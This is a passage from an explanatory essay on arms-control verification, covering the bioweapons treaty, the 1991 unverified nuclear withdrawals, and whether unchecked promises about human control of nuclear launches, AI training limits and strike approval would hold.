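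The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Washington had opposed verification measures for the Biological Weapons Convention for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advises the treaty's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details of Trump's proposal. AI could help inspectors search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns. But much of the same laboratory equipment is used for both vaccines and weapons, so governments would still have to let inspectors in to see the work.

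Other unverified promises have changed what armies do. In autumn 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from service, without a treaty or inspections. Both countries removed thousands of them, although American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promise. Both leaders wanted the withdrawals anyway, partly because they feared losing control of weapons as the Soviet Union broke up.

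Neither the US nor China has much reason to break the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, because neither has much to gain from letting software launch them. Even without inspections, the promise can influence what engineers build and how officers train, and it gives officers grounds to object to an automatic system. If a government broke the promise and an accident followed, other countries would have a clear reason to blame that government.

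A limit on training runs is different, because a state could gain by secretly breaking it, as in the prisoner's dilemma version of the AI race. Without checks, the limit would mainly restrain the more honest side. A promise to require human approval of strikes falls in between. Commanders want to avoid killing the wrong people, so an unchecked promise may affect military training and routine operations, but they will be tempted to abandon it in a war once they start losing ships while waiting for approval.
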